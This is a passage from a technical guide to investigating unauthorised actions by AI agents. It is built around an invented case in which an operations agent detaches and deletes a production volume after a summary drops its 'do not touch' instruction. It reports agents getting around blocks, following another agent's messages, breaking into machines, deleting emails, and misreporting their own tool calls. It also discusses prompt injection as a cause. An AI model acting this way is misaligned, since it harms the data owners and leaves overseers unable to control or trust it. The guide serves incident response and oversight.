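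The kind of refusal can also matter in law. Mondaq suggests that breach of contract may be the most immediate legal issue in the AISI case, given GitHub's terms, while laws against unauthorised computer access may be relevant to Anthropic's incidents and the Hugging Face intrusion. An investigator should therefore keep a record of the terms of service and access settings at the time of the action, because the system's owner may tighten both afterwards.

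### What the US agencies call a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published practices that use a narrower category than unauthorised action, the "SI control incident". The agencies define this as an event in which at least one agent does something significant and "uninstructed" that undermines the operator's own "explicit or implicit" rules or safeguards that set the limits of the task or keep the agent under human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it, as The Vanguard USA reports. If an event only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, the agencies call it a near-miss.

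The reference to adversarial sources excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, or by a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into the model. The agencies treat these actions as instructed, according to The National Law Review. The wording also excludes minor actions, actions the operator ordered, and actions that break the affected owner's rules but none of the operator's.

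An incident caused by an AI system differs from a conventional cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. NIST has used a similar division in a presentation, with AI as the "object" in one category and the "subject" in the other. The two categories can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without being instructed to.

The AISI case fits the definition easily, since "implicit" covers limits that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's incidents are more doubtful, because the operator told the models to break into machines. But the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, which suggests that they would count at least some of Anthropic's incidents. In the Medicare case, the blocks belonged to the Australian government, so whether the case fits depends on whether OpenAI had at least an implicit policy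 against getting around such blocks. OpenAI's statement that it did not intend the actions suggests that it had one.

The AISI agents that followed another agent's messages are harder to classify. If the agent that left the messages was an "adversarial source", the agents that followed them were acting on instructions and fall outside the definition. Splitting one chain of events this way would be odd, and an investigator would do better to treat it as a single incident.

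TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects to the document's exclusion of injected and backdoored agents and its focus on AI developers. Under the practices, however, operators should notify parties whose systems an agent has compromised. Excluding attacks is also reasonable if the aim is to learn how agents behave when they aren't attacked. But a company that has lost a production volume must contain the damage and preserve the evidence whether or not the agent was attacked. It should investigate any suspected unauthorised action and decide later whether the event was a control incident.

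### Five explanations for one deletion

Suppose the company's first evidence is a line in the storage provider's log showing that the shared service account deleted V7 at 09:14. At least five explanations fit that log line.

| Explanation | What would have happened to V7 | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed action | The agent still had the instruction to leave production volumes alone, and deleted V7 anyway | The model's context at 09:14 |
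| Prompt injection | An attacker edited the runbook so that an agent would delete V7 | The runbook's revision history and the editor's login records |
| Stolen credentials | An intruder used the shared account directly, and no agent was involved | The agents' transcripts and the network address behind the request |
| Operator error | A colleague listed V7 as disposable by mistake | The revision history and the colleague's explanation |
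| Badly worded instruction | The engineer meant test volumes but approved "unused volumes" | The approval screen and the engineer's account |

Prompt injection and operator error would have left the same sentence in the runbook. They differ only in who wrote it and why, and a named account doesn't prove who wrote it if someone else could have been using the account. Investigators would also have to prove that the sentence influenced the model.

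More than one explanation can be true at once. In some of AISI's runs, a badly configured prompt and conduct that nobody had requested both played a part. With V7, a colleague's mistake in the runbook may have mattered only because the engineer's approval was so broad. A form that allows only one cause would omit the other in cases like these.

Evidence for some explanations takes longer to obtain than evidence for others. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert, but needed hours and days to review them. Its account, published a week after the alert on 4 August, still could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The company might have the storage log within minutes and the transcripts within hours, but still not know a week later who edited the runbook.

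Until then, the company should record the incident as an "unauthorised action, cause unknown", or as only "suspected" if the original instructions are still missing. It should choose immediate precautions based on the further harm that could occur under each remaining explanation. An intruder with the shared password could delete another volume that afternoon, so the company should change the password before it knows whether there is one. It should also save copies of the records the investigation will need, then pause the other two agents and stop them from using the runbook. If the cause proves to be the wording of the approval, these precautions will have taken only a few hours' work.

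## The context and retrieved material the model was given

To learn what the model was responding to when it deleted V7, an investigator needs the input that the software sent for that response. This is true even if the company still has the whole conversation, including the instruction "do not touch production volumes". By 09:14 the software had replaced that part of the conversation with a summary, and the model received only the summary. From the full conversation alone, the company might conclude that the model read the instruction and deleted V7 anyway.

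### How the conversation and the context differ

A saved conversation usually contains only what the user typed and what the agent replied, but the context also includes text that the user may never see. OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue connected to her email, builds its system instructions partly from files in a workspace folder, such as a description of its personality, notes about its tools and a file of memories. The user or the agent can edit these files at any time, so two requests a minute apart may carry different instructions even if the conversation hasn't changed.

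Software also removes text from the context. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested a method that keeps about the last 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces older results with a short placeholder. (A token is a fragment of text, about four characters in English.) If the transcript still has the full results, an investigator could easily assume that the model still had access to a warning that had been removed. The order of the text can also differ from the order on the screen, which matters because models tend to underuse information in the middle of a long context, as Salle and colleagues note.

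### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) looked for the traces OpenClaw leaves on a computer. They installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian Linux, performed a series of actions, and saved an image of the disk after each one. They compared successive images to see which files each action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They also read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it stores data, and checked the files they found against what they had put in.

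They sort the artefacts, which are the traces that software leaves behind, into five groups.

| Group | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The model's reasoning, or the provider's summary of it, in the session transcript |
| Identity and configuration | Settings and their backups, personality files, credentials for model providers |
| Knowledge | Memory files, a profile of the user, a searchable index of memories |
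| Communication | Messages sent through services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and files from users |
| Actions | Tool calls and their results, scheduled jobs, tasks passed to subagents |

The session transcript is the richest source, with evidence for all five groups. OpenClaw keeps it even after a user deletes the session, because deletion only renames the file. Yet OpenClaw does not permanently store the context it assembles for the model. An investigator has to approximate it from other files, each with gaps:

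- The session index may list the workspace files that went into the system instructions, with their lengths. It does not contain their text or the full tool descriptions, and it may cover only the latest state or be missing altogether.
- The transcript includes the contents of files that the agent read or edited, so an investigator can partly rebuild earlier versions. Edits that the user made directly do not appear there.
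- The logs sometimes list the tools that the model had available. An investigator has to match these entries to a session by time, and OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours. The clean-up runs when the program starts, so restarting OpenClaw two days after an incident could delete the log of it.

Gruber and Hilgert examined only files on disk, on one operating system. OpenClaw was also changing quickly, so other versions may keep more. But their result shows that a very detailed transcript can still leave out the model's input.

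Running the agent again would not reliably recover the context the model was given. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same action under the same conditions, the OpenClaw agent did not always leave the same traces. Asked for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. A second run may therefore assemble a different context from the first.

### Summaries and memories as evidence

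Summaries often omit instructions like the one about production volumes. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real programming sessions in which the software had summarised the conversation at least once, and used a language model to identify 269 constraints that users had set before a summary. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the constraints describing what to build, but 36.8% of those describing what the agent should not do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, and that the task can continue without the prohibitions.

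Losses also accumulate, because the model writes each summary from a context that begins with the previous one. On a benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73, although the software explicitly asked both to preserve constraints.

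Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that the summaries in their main tests kept an average of only 17% of constraints, far below the 81% kept in the 44 programming sessions. The set-up probably explains much of the gap, since they mostly tested smaller open models and inserted the constraints into long, unrelated conversations. Neither figure is a good estimate for another company's agent. A company can get its own estimate by putting a known instruction into test conversations and checking whether the summaries keep it.

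A lost instruction is also not proof of what caused an action. Wang and colleagues ran 100 sessions modelled on Yue's inbox incident, in which they told an agent to suggest deletions and not to act until told. No agent deleted anything before the software summarised the conversation, but 30 did afterwards. Their counts can be broken down further:

| | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
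| Summary dropped the instruction | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| Summary kept the instruction | 25 | 2 (8%) |

Most agents that lost the instruction still deleted nothing, and two deleted emails despite having it. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction after the same summaries, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is better evidence than the table that losing the instruction caused deletions, because only the instruction changed. The company would need to replay its own agent's inputs with the lost sentence restored to judge how much its loss contributed to the deletion of V7.

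For each summary, the company should save the text it replaced, the summary, the prompt used to produce it and the name of the model that wrote it. The context may be summarised several times between an instruction and an action, and the investigator needs every summary to find the one that dropped the instruction. One method that Salle and colleagues tested saves the full context to disk before each summary and tells the agent where the file is, so that the agent can look up lost details. No model scored better with it, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. But the file gives an investigator the text that the summary replaced, and a company can save it without telling the agent.

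As with Codex, encryption may prevent the company from reading the summary. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes the item its summarising service returns as "not intended to be human-interpretable", and xAI tells customers to treat its version as opaque. A customer can store such an item but can't search it for a missing instruction. With OpenAI's separate summarising service, the customer sends in the full context, so it can keep a readable copy of what the summary replaced. OpenAI's servers can also hold the earlier conversation while the customer sends only the newest message. The customer's log would then contain one message per request, and an investigator would have to join many of them together and still might not know what the model received.

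Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which software extracts the user's constraints and adds them to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints. The extracted list would also be useful evidence, because it would show which constraints the software had identified before the action.

A mistake saved in an agent's memory can affect its actions long after the conversation that produced it. In OpenClaw, for example, the agent adds an entry to a daily file when a user asks it to remember something, and later sessions read the recent files. An investigator needs to know who or what wrote the entry, when, from which conversation, and which later requests included it.

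### What to save for each request

The best place to record the input is the last point before it leaves the company's own systems, after the software has made every addition and cut. A practitioner's guide, tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics*, gives the same advice to teams that can log only one version of a prompt. The record for each request should contain:

- the exact input in the order sent, with system instructions, tool descriptions, memories and messages;
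- the model the company requested, and the model and version that responded;
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of each token;
- the version of the agent's software and its configuration;
- any trimming or summarising since the previous request, with the text removed;
- the time, and an identifier that links the request to the response and any tool calls.

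Recording both the model requested and the model that responded is worthwhile because a general model name may refer to different versions over time. If the company saves only the general name, it may later replay the request on a different version and wrongly conclude that the agent would not have deleted V7. Replaying the request with the wrong sampling settings could lead to the same mistake.

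Much of this list has standard field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, covers both model names and the sampling settings. However, software following the standard records messages and system instructions only if someone turns this on, and may shorten them even then. The standard recommends against recording tool descriptions by default because they can be large. It also warns that messages may contain personal information, which is a good reason to restrict access to them.

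A company can therefore follow the standard and have no copy of what its model read. It would probably have the length of each input. If one request had 118,000 tokens and the next had 20,000, the software very likely cut or summarised the conversation in between, but the lengths would not show which sentences it dropped.

### Retrieved material

Saving the exact input preserves the words of a retrieved document but may not show where they came from. For each retrieval, the company also needs the query, the time, the passages returned, the source and revision of each passage, a hash of its text, and which passages entered the context, because a search might return ten passages when the software has room for three. If the software later removes a passage to save space, the record should show that too, since a runbook in the context at 09:06 might be gone by 09:14.

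A saved copy of the retrieved passage is more reliable than a link or a revision number. A link opens the live runbook, which a colleague might correct within an hour of the deletion. A revision number is better than a link, but it works only while the document system keeps old revisions. It can also mislead if the agent searches a separate index. If the company rebuilds that index overnight, a search could return yesterday's text when the live document already has a newer revision.

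*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes an Agent Execution Record, a structured file of an agent's actions, findings and stated reasons. Vispute and Kadam also compare this record with independent logs. For retrieval, they record what entered the agent's context rather than everything the agent could have queried. If the operations agent could also have searched an inventory that correctly listed V7 as a production volume, a record of available sources would include that inventory and might suggest that the agent knew what V7 was. A record of what it retrieved would show that it had read only the runbook.

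Knowing which sources the agent could have consulted is still useful for deciding on a repair. If it had access to the inventory, the company can make it check the inventory before every deletion. If it didn't, the company has to give it access first. But the list of available sources belongs with the agent's configuration, so that investigators don't mistake it for a list of what the model read.

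The company could learn from a record like Vispute and Kadam's sample, or one like the example in the OpenTelemetry standard, that the agent had retrieved the runbook, but not whether that copy listed V7. The sample gives a search query, the identifiers of three passages and their total length of 2,840 tokens, but no revision or hash. The example in OpenTelemetry's retrieval fields has only an identifier and a score for each document.

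### A sample record for V7

This invented record combines the items above for the request that led to the deletion. It shows only the first few characters of each SHA-256 hash, a common type of hash. The full texts are in storage, and the record excerpts only the relevant lines.

The agent software, ops-agent 3.8.1, sent request 0914-2 at 09:14:05. It requested model-x, and model-x-2026-08-12 responded. The temperature was 0.7 and top-p was 1.0, with no seed. The input was 31,400 tokens long, with the SHA-256 hash 9c1e... It contained, in order, the system instructions (4b07...), the tool descriptions (e2d9...), a summary (71fa...) and 14 later messages (0d3c...).

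At 09:03:10, model-x-2026-08-12 wrote summary 71fa... to replace 118,200 tokens of text (SHA-256 a8e2...). The replaced text included the instruction "...do not touch production volumes...", which does not appear in the available excerpt of the summary: "Goal: free disk space on the reporting server. Next: find unused volumes..."

RETRIEVED PASSAGE c55b...
query            "volumes safe to delete"
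returned         09:06:42, one passage
source           runbook "Disk clean-up", revision 18
text             "Disposable volumes: V3, V7, V12"
in context       from 09:06:44, still present at 09:14:05
```

An investigator would not find the instruction in the input of request 0914-2 but would find it in the text that the summary replaced, so the instruction was lost when the summary replaced that text at 09:03:10. For the runbook, the investigator would compare revision 18 with revision 17 in the document system. If revision 17 lists only V3 and V12, the latest edit introduced the error.

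The company now knows that the model was working without the prohibition and with a runbook that called V7 disposable, so it can rule out that the agent still had the prohibition and ignored it. It does not yet know whether the missing prohibition or the runbook mattered more, or whether the person who edited the runbook made an honest mistake.

### Complete copies or changes only

The simplest way to keep this evidence is to save a complete copy of every input, but each copy repeats nearly all of the one before, so the files grow quickly. The company can instead save each new piece of text once and, for each request, keep an ordered list of the pieces and a hash of the complete input. The sample record above works this way.

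A rough estimate shows the difference. Assume that:

- a run has 200 requests, and the software summarises the conversation once, after the first 100;
- each half starts with an input of 20,000 tokens, and every later request adds 1,000, so that the longest input is 119,000 tokens, a little above the 100,000 at which Wang and colleagues' inbox agent summarised;
- a token takes four bytes, and nobody compresses the files;
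- the list of pieces, the hashes and the settings take one kilobyte per request.

For *n* requests that start at *F* tokens and grow by *d* tokens each time, the two methods store

complete copies: *nF* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens

changes only: *F* + *d*(*n* − 1) tokens.

With *n* = 100, *F* = 20,000 and *d* = 1,000, each half of the run needs 6.95 million tokens as complete copies and 119,000 as changes. The whole run takes about 55.6 megabytes as complete copies. Storing it as changes takes about 1.15 megabytes, including the lists and hashes, which is 48 times less.

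If the company has 1,000 such runs a day and keeps the records for 180 days, it will hold about 10 terabytes if it stores complete copies, or 0.2 terabytes if it stores only the changes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, that would cost about $200 or $4 a month. A company of this size can afford either, so cost is not a good reason to keep neither. With a thousand times as many runs, the choice would matter much more, because the monthly cost would be about $200,000 or $4,000.

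The ratio depends mostly on how many requests the agent makes between summaries. For a run of only ten requests, it would be about eight. In a ten-step comparison that they call preliminary, Vispute and Kadam give about 560 kilobytes for cumulative snapshots and 25 to 130 kilobytes for their record, a ratio of between 4 and 22. Their record can be small partly because saving the raw text is optional. Without that text, it could not show whether the instruction about production volumes was still there.

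If only changes are saved and one early piece is missing, the investigator can't fully rebuild any later input that used it. The investigator can detect the fault because the rebuilt version won't match the hash of the complete input, but can't recover the missing words from the hash. Someone also has to maintain the program that puts the pieces together.

The company could save only the changes to the model's input for ordinary requests, and a complete copy whenever the software summarises the conversation or the model's response includes a request to delete something. The software still has the input in memory when the response arrives, so it can decide then whether to save a complete copy. A complete copy in this example averages 278 kilobytes, so ten would add less than three megabytes to a run.

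## Tool access, tool calls and system state

The saved input for request 0914-2 shows what the model had been given when it generated the tool call to delete V7. It does not show whether the deletion ran, what else the agent had done, or what the company lost. An investigator has to answer five questions separately, because a single record rarely contains enough evidence to answer more than one of them.

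| Question | Record that answers it | Tempting substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools did the software describe to the model? | The tool descriptions in the saved input | Today's settings, which may have changed |
| Which tools could the agent reach? | The programs, logins, permissions and network rules in force at the time | The list of tools in the input |
| Which calls did the model request? | The model's saved response | The agent's summary of its work |
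| Which calls ran? | The logs of the component that ran them and the system that received them | The model's request |
| What changed? | The state of the affected system before and after | A result such as "success" |

An agent may be able to do much more than the list of tools in its input suggests. If the operations agent has a tool named "run command", the input lists one tool, but the agent can use it to start any program its login allows, perhaps including one that controls the company's storage. The agent may also be able to do less than the list suggests because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, a tool may be offline or may refuse requests after receiving too many in a short time.

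A company should therefore keep an inventory with each tool's version, the program behind it, the login it uses, the systems it can contact and the operations it can't undo. OpenClaw has no such inventory. Gruber and Hilgert found that its session index may list tools by name but does not identify the code that runs them. Its old settings are easier to recover, because OpenClaw keeps dated backups of its main settings file. An investigator can use the latest backup from before the incident to approximate the settings in force at the time.

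### An agent's report of success

After the deletion, the agent might tell the engineer, "I removed V7 and freed 500 GB." The model generates that sentence like any other text, so it could do so without having requested a tool call. If it did request one, its report is only as reliable as the tool result in its context. A storage provider may reply "accepted" as soon as it has queued a deletion that later fails. Ezell and colleagues also mention agents that miss errors because they can't see all the logs of the code they run. The agent may also report that the deletion failed if its software stops waiting for a slow reply, even though the provider finished the deletion a minute later.

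The report is still worth keeping, since it shows what the engineer was told. The tool-call entries in a transcript are much better evidence of the calls, because the agent's software writes them. OpenClaw gives each requested call an identifier and records the result with the same identifier, a time and an error flag. For shell commands, it may also save the duration and the exit code, a number that shows whether the program finished normally. Separate log entries for the start and end of each call contain the same identifier. Gruber and Hilgert suggest that a call found in those logs but missing from the transcript may indicate tampering.

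### One tool call in full

This is an invented record of the call that deleted V7.

| Field | Value | Use in the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 5e1b... | Finds the other records of the same run |
| Model request | 0914-2 | Leads back to the saved input |
| Tool-call identifier | call-88 | Matches the result to the model's request |
| Tool and arguments | delete_volume, volume V7, region eu-1 | Shows exactly what the software sent |
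| Executing component | storage-tools 2.4.0, container c-41 | Shows which program ran the call, and where |
| Start | 09:14:10.2 | Places the call in the timeline |
| End | 09:14:10.9 | Shows when the reply arrived |
| Result | "deletion accepted" | Shows what the provider replied |
| Error | none | Distinguishes a failed call from an empty result |
| Provider's identifier | stg-5531 | Finds the request in the provider's own log |

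The executing component should save everything down to the start time before it sends the request, and add the rest when the reply arrives, so that a crash mid-call leaves a partial record instead of none. It should record the arguments it sent, including any defaults the software filled in, because a default region can send a correct-looking request to the wrong place. If the software retries a call, each attempt needs its own entry.

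In the provider's log, stg-5531 arrived at 09:14:10.6 and the deletion finished at 09:14:38. The reply "accepted" was accurate, but V7 was not deleted until 27 seconds later.

### Joining the records

Time alone is a poor way to match entries in different logs, and identifiers that the logs have in common are more dependable. Three agents share the account used to delete V7, and SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, notes that an agent can make hundreds of requests within seconds.

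OpenTelemetry records each timed operation as a span. All spans in a run share a trace identifier, and each also has the identifier of the operation that started it, so software can arrange them in a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows such a tree for VS Code Copilot, a programming assistant. One span covers the whole agent run, and below it are spans for each model call and each tool call.

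The tree must also cover calls that the agent's software passes to another program. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Its maintainers have accepted a proposal that documents where the trace identifier goes in such a request. In the proposal's example, a weather request includes a 32-character trace identifier and a 16-character identifier for the calling operation. If the receiving program records both, its spans join the same tree.

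The tree often stops at the company's boundary, because an outside provider may not save its customers' trace identifiers. For V7 the joins would run as follows:

| From | To | Joined by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | Log of storage-tools | Trace identifier and call-88 |
| Log of storage-tools | Storage provider's log | stg-5531 |
| Storage provider's log | Database log | Volume, server and time |
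| Log of storage-tools | Network log | Network addresses, ports and time |

A tool call may have run even if no trace identifier links its records. According to *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, the software logs any error in attaching the identifier and makes the call anyway. This is sensible for a tool that only reads data, but the company may prefer to refuse a call to a tool that deletes storage volumes if it can't first save a record of the call.

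The default settings in OpenTelemetry's conventions leave a larger gap because they omit a tool call's arguments and results, as they do messages. The conventions recommend recording the tool's name and, where available, the call identifier, so the company would know that delete_volume ran at 09:14 but not which volume it deleted. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text of model inputs and outputs separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the span, which would also suit tool arguments. Many companies also keep only a random sample of traces to save money. If this company kept one run in ten, there would be a 90% chance that it had no trace of the deletion, so it should exempt every call that can change something from sampling.

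These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The fields described here come from the version before the move. A company can use them now, but should save the version number with each record so that an investigator can interpret the fields. Wang, writing for a company that sells gateways (relays for model and tool traffic), acknowledges that a gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it. Tools that run on the agent's own machine need to be recorded separately.

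### Comparing clocks

Database and network logs still have to be matched partly by time, and the order of the approval and the deletion depends on clocks in two systems. Synchronising the clocks beforehand is best, but an investigator can check them afterwards if the two systems exchanged a message. Suppose one system sends the message at *s* and receives an acknowledgement at *r*, both by its own clock, and the other system logs the arrival at *x*. The arrival must have happened between *s* and *r*, so the other clock is ahead by an amount between

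*x* − *r* and *x* − *s*.

A negative result means that it is behind.

Suppose the agent's software sent the approval request at 09:11:30.0 and received an acknowledgement at 09:11:30.4, while the approval system logged the request's arrival at 09:11:31.1. The approval system's clock was then between 0.7 and 1.1 seconds ahead of the agent's, far too little to reverse the order of events two minutes apart. If it had logged the arrival at 09:08:31 instead, its clock would have been about three minutes behind, and an approval logged at 09:12 would have come at about 09:15 on the agent's clock, after the deletion. This method assumes that the approval system logged the request on arrival and that nobody reset either clock in between.

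### The agent's account against three recorders

Vispute and Kadam, whose Agent Execution Record includes the agent's own account of its steps, propose checking that account against three recorders that the agent does not control:

- A program wrapped around each tool server logs every request and reply.
- A hook in the command shell logs each command, with its arguments and the time, just before it runs.
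- A background program logs every file that appears, changes or disappears in the agent's working folders.

The agent can read these logs but has no permission to change them. After the run, another program compares them with the agent's account. It looks for calls that appear in only one of the two, which the agent may have invented or left out, then checks whether the tool names and inputs match, and produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1. In Vispute and Kadam's own deployment, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn. A log of the request is enough to reveal that error, whatever the agent's reasoning was.

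The recorders do not capture everything. If a Python script starts other programs without using the shell, the shell hook would log only the command that launched the script. A command logged before it runs may still fail. All three recorders run in the agent's own environment, so none can confirm that V7 disappeared from the provider's storage.

Vispute and Kadam have so far only planned the evaluation. They intend to report average fidelity scores, the kinds of mismatch, and whether scores are lower in more complex investigations. They also plan to have experts rate the agent's stated intentions at 50 randomly chosen steps. The Montreal example shows that such errors happen, but there are no figures yet for how often, how many the comparison catches, or how many false alarms it raises. A single score could also hide a serious omission. If an agent makes 200 calls and leaves only the deletion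 of V7 out of its account, the account still covers 99.5% of them. The company should look at every unmatched call that changed something, however high the score is.

### System state before and after

Copying every system in full before every call would be impractical. Settings and permissions change rarely, so the company can save each version once, with the time it took effect. It can keep old revisions of files, and a backup of each database plus a log of later changes. Lists of running processes, open files and network connections go out of date within seconds, so the company can save them at regular intervals and again before any call that deletes or overwrites something.

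Comparing two states shows what changed but not who changed it. If V7 existed at 09:00 and was gone at 10:00, anyone or anything using the shared account could have deleted it. The comparison also picks up unrelated changes. Gruber and Hilgert had to filter out background activity even on a virtual machine used only for their experiments, and a busy production server would have far more. The investigator needs the tool-call record to connect a change to an agent, and the before and after states to show that the call had an effect.

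Some agent actions affect systems that the agent never contacted. SC Media gives the example of a changed database record that triggers automated workflows elsewhere before anyone notices the incident. After V7 disappeared, for instance, a nightly job might have deleted its backups because the volume no longer existed.

Agents often run in containers, isolated environments with their own files and processes, which the operator's software may delete as soon as a run ends. Deletion destroys the container's temporary files and local logs. The software should send logs elsewhere during the run, record exactly which container image it used and, before deleting the container, save any files the agent added or changed. It can also keep the whole container for a few days if the run included a destructive call. Other traces expire almost as fast. For example, OpenClaw by default removes each entry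 from its list of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) within about an hour of creating it.

### Containing the incident without losing the evidence

Evidence starts to disappear the moment an incident occurs, says Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*. Firewall logs of connections to AI services are likely to go first, and any further use of a computer can overwrite evidence in its memory. Some of her clients took three days to discover that they couldn't find the logs she had asked for, or had never kept them. Wityak gave no figures and was talking about employees who use AI without permission, but someone investigating an agent would need many of the same logs.

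This creates a conflict. Shutting down the operations agent is the surest way to stop it deleting another volume, but it also erases the memory of its processes, and perhaps the whole container. Leaving it running to collect evidence risks more damage. The company can avoid most of the conflict by first removing the agent's ability to do harm from outside the machine:

1. Save the shared account's current permissions, then block deletions at the storage provider and change the account's password.
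2. Suspend the automatic deletion of logs, containers, backups and recently deleted volumes.
3. Pause the agents' containers. This freezes their processes but keeps their memory.
4. Copy the memory, the lists of processes and network connections, and the temporary files.
5. Copy the logs, starting with those that expire soonest.
6. Copy the disks and settings.
7. Stop the containers and begin repairs, working on copies wherever possible.

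Investigators should record the permissions first, because blocking deletions overwrites the setting that allowed this deletion. They should also check the provider's queue, because pausing an agent doesn't cancel requests it has already sent. Software could perhaps have saved V7 during the 27 seconds its deletion took, but a person probably couldn't have.

This order works when the company controls the system at risk. If an agent is attacking somebody else's server, or nobody can block its access within a minute or two, the company should disconnect or stop the agent at once, even if this loses evidence. Few people could work through seven steps from memory during an incident, so most of the steps should be in a script that staff have tried out in a drill.

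### Was V7 in use, and can it be restored?

The company lists V7 in its inventory as a production volume, but that label may be out of date. These invented findings would establish whether a service was using V7 and whether the company can recover the data.

| Record | Finding |
|---|---|
| Storage provider's attachment history | Server db-2 had V7 attached until 09:14:02 |
| Activity figures for V7 | Writes continued until 09:14:01 |
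| Open files on db-2 at 09:10 | The orders database had files open on V7 |
| Database log | Disk errors began at 09:14:02 |
| List of backups | The latest copy dates from 02:00 |
| Encryption key for the backup | Still active |
| Trial restoration to a new volume | The database opened and passed its integrity check |

The writes and the open files show that the orders database was using V7 that morning. The attachment alone would not show this, since a server can keep a disk attached for years without using it.

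V7 was also detached from db-2 eight seconds before the deletion request. Some storage providers refuse to delete an attached volume, so the investigator should look for an earlier call that detached it. The storage-tools log shows that the agent detached V7 in call-87, at 09:14:01. The deletion was therefore not the agent's only destructive call, and the service failed before V7 was deleted. Detaching V7 also made it look unused. If the company had saved the volume's state only immediately before the deletion, the record would show an unattached volume and appear to confirm the runbook, so the company needs the state from before the first change in the run.

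A log entry showing that a backup finished doesn't prove that anyone can restore it, because the file may be damaged or the company may have lost the key. The trial restoration is therefore the most important line in the table. The investigator should also search the provider's log for calls that deleted backups, in case the agent's clean-up went further than V7.

Restoring the 02:00 copy would lose about seven hours and 14 minutes of orders. If the database sent its log of changes to another volume, the company can apply those changes to the restored copy and recover nearly all of the orders. If the log was also on V7, recovery depends on the provider keeping deleted volumes for a time, and on somebody extending that time before it runs out.

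## Agent identity and authorisation checks

The storage provider's log names only the shared account, which any of the three agents, or an intruder with the password, could have used. The company can trace the deletion of V7 to one agent only because storage-tools saved identifiers that link its log to the provider's. If the agent had sent the request from a script instead, or if the storage-tools log had expired, the company would have had little more than the account name.

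### Six identifiers

In the question "Which agent did it?", "agent" may mean a model, a configuration, a single run or a login. The company needs six identifiers to answer the question fully.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Value for V7 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model that generated the tool call | model-x-2026-08-12 |
| Deployed agent | A model with its own instructions, tools and permissions | ops-2, one of three |
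| Run | One task from start to finish | 5e1b... |
| Credential | The password, key or token that the service received | Password of the account svc-ops |
| Person acted for | Whoever gave the agent the task | analyst-14, who asked for disk space at 09:00 |
| Accountable owner | Whoever answers for the agent's permissions and continued use | The head of infrastructure |

An investigator who knows the model, agent, workload (a running program, such as a container) or run behind an action can't reliably work out the others from it. Several agents may use the same model, and each may have several runs in progress. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, separates the identities of the model, the agent and the workload from the authority that a person delegates to them. It has no separate category for the run, but one container can serve several runs in turn,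 so an investigator who knows only the container may still not know which run took the action.

The analyst decided to ask for more disk space, while the head of infrastructure decided to let an agent that could delete volumes do the work. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance from CISA and other agencies recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity. It also quotes a commentator who wants each agent to have a human owner who approves what it can do.

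Identifiers should also never be reused. If the company retired ops-2 and gave its name to a new agent a month later, a search for "ops-2" would mix the records of both. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an Anthropic employee, gives each agent an identifier that the platform cannot reassign.

Even a complete set of identifiers doesn't show whose instructions the agent was following. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, current methods authenticate the container of an identity but not its content. An agent compromised by a prompt injection still has valid credentials, and its requests look normal in the log.

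### From a user to a service

Suppose the operations agent, ops-2, had handed the clean-up to a sub-agent instead of deleting V7 itself. Authority would have passed from the analyst to ops-2 and then to the sub-agent, which would have called the storage provider. The provider's log should name the analyst, ops-2 and the sub-agent.

OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a service, can do this. A program presents a token, which is typically a signed piece of data describing what its holder may do. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a specification from 2020, describe how a program can trade one token for another. Here it would work as follows:

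1. The analyst logs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token with analyst-14 as its subject. The token can also state that ops-2 may act for the analyst.
2. ops-2 sends the server the analyst's token and a token of its own. The server checks both and issues a new token, with analyst-14 as the subject and ops-2 as the actor.
3. ops-2 passes the new token to the sub-agent, which exchanges it in the same way. The server makes the sub-agent the current actor and keeps ops-2 as a previous one.
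4. The sub-agent presents the result to the storage provider, which checks the signature and logs the token's contents with the request.

Slightly simplified, the final token would contain:

```
{
  "sub":   "analyst-14",
  "aud":   "storage-provider",
  "scope": "delete-volume",
  "act": {
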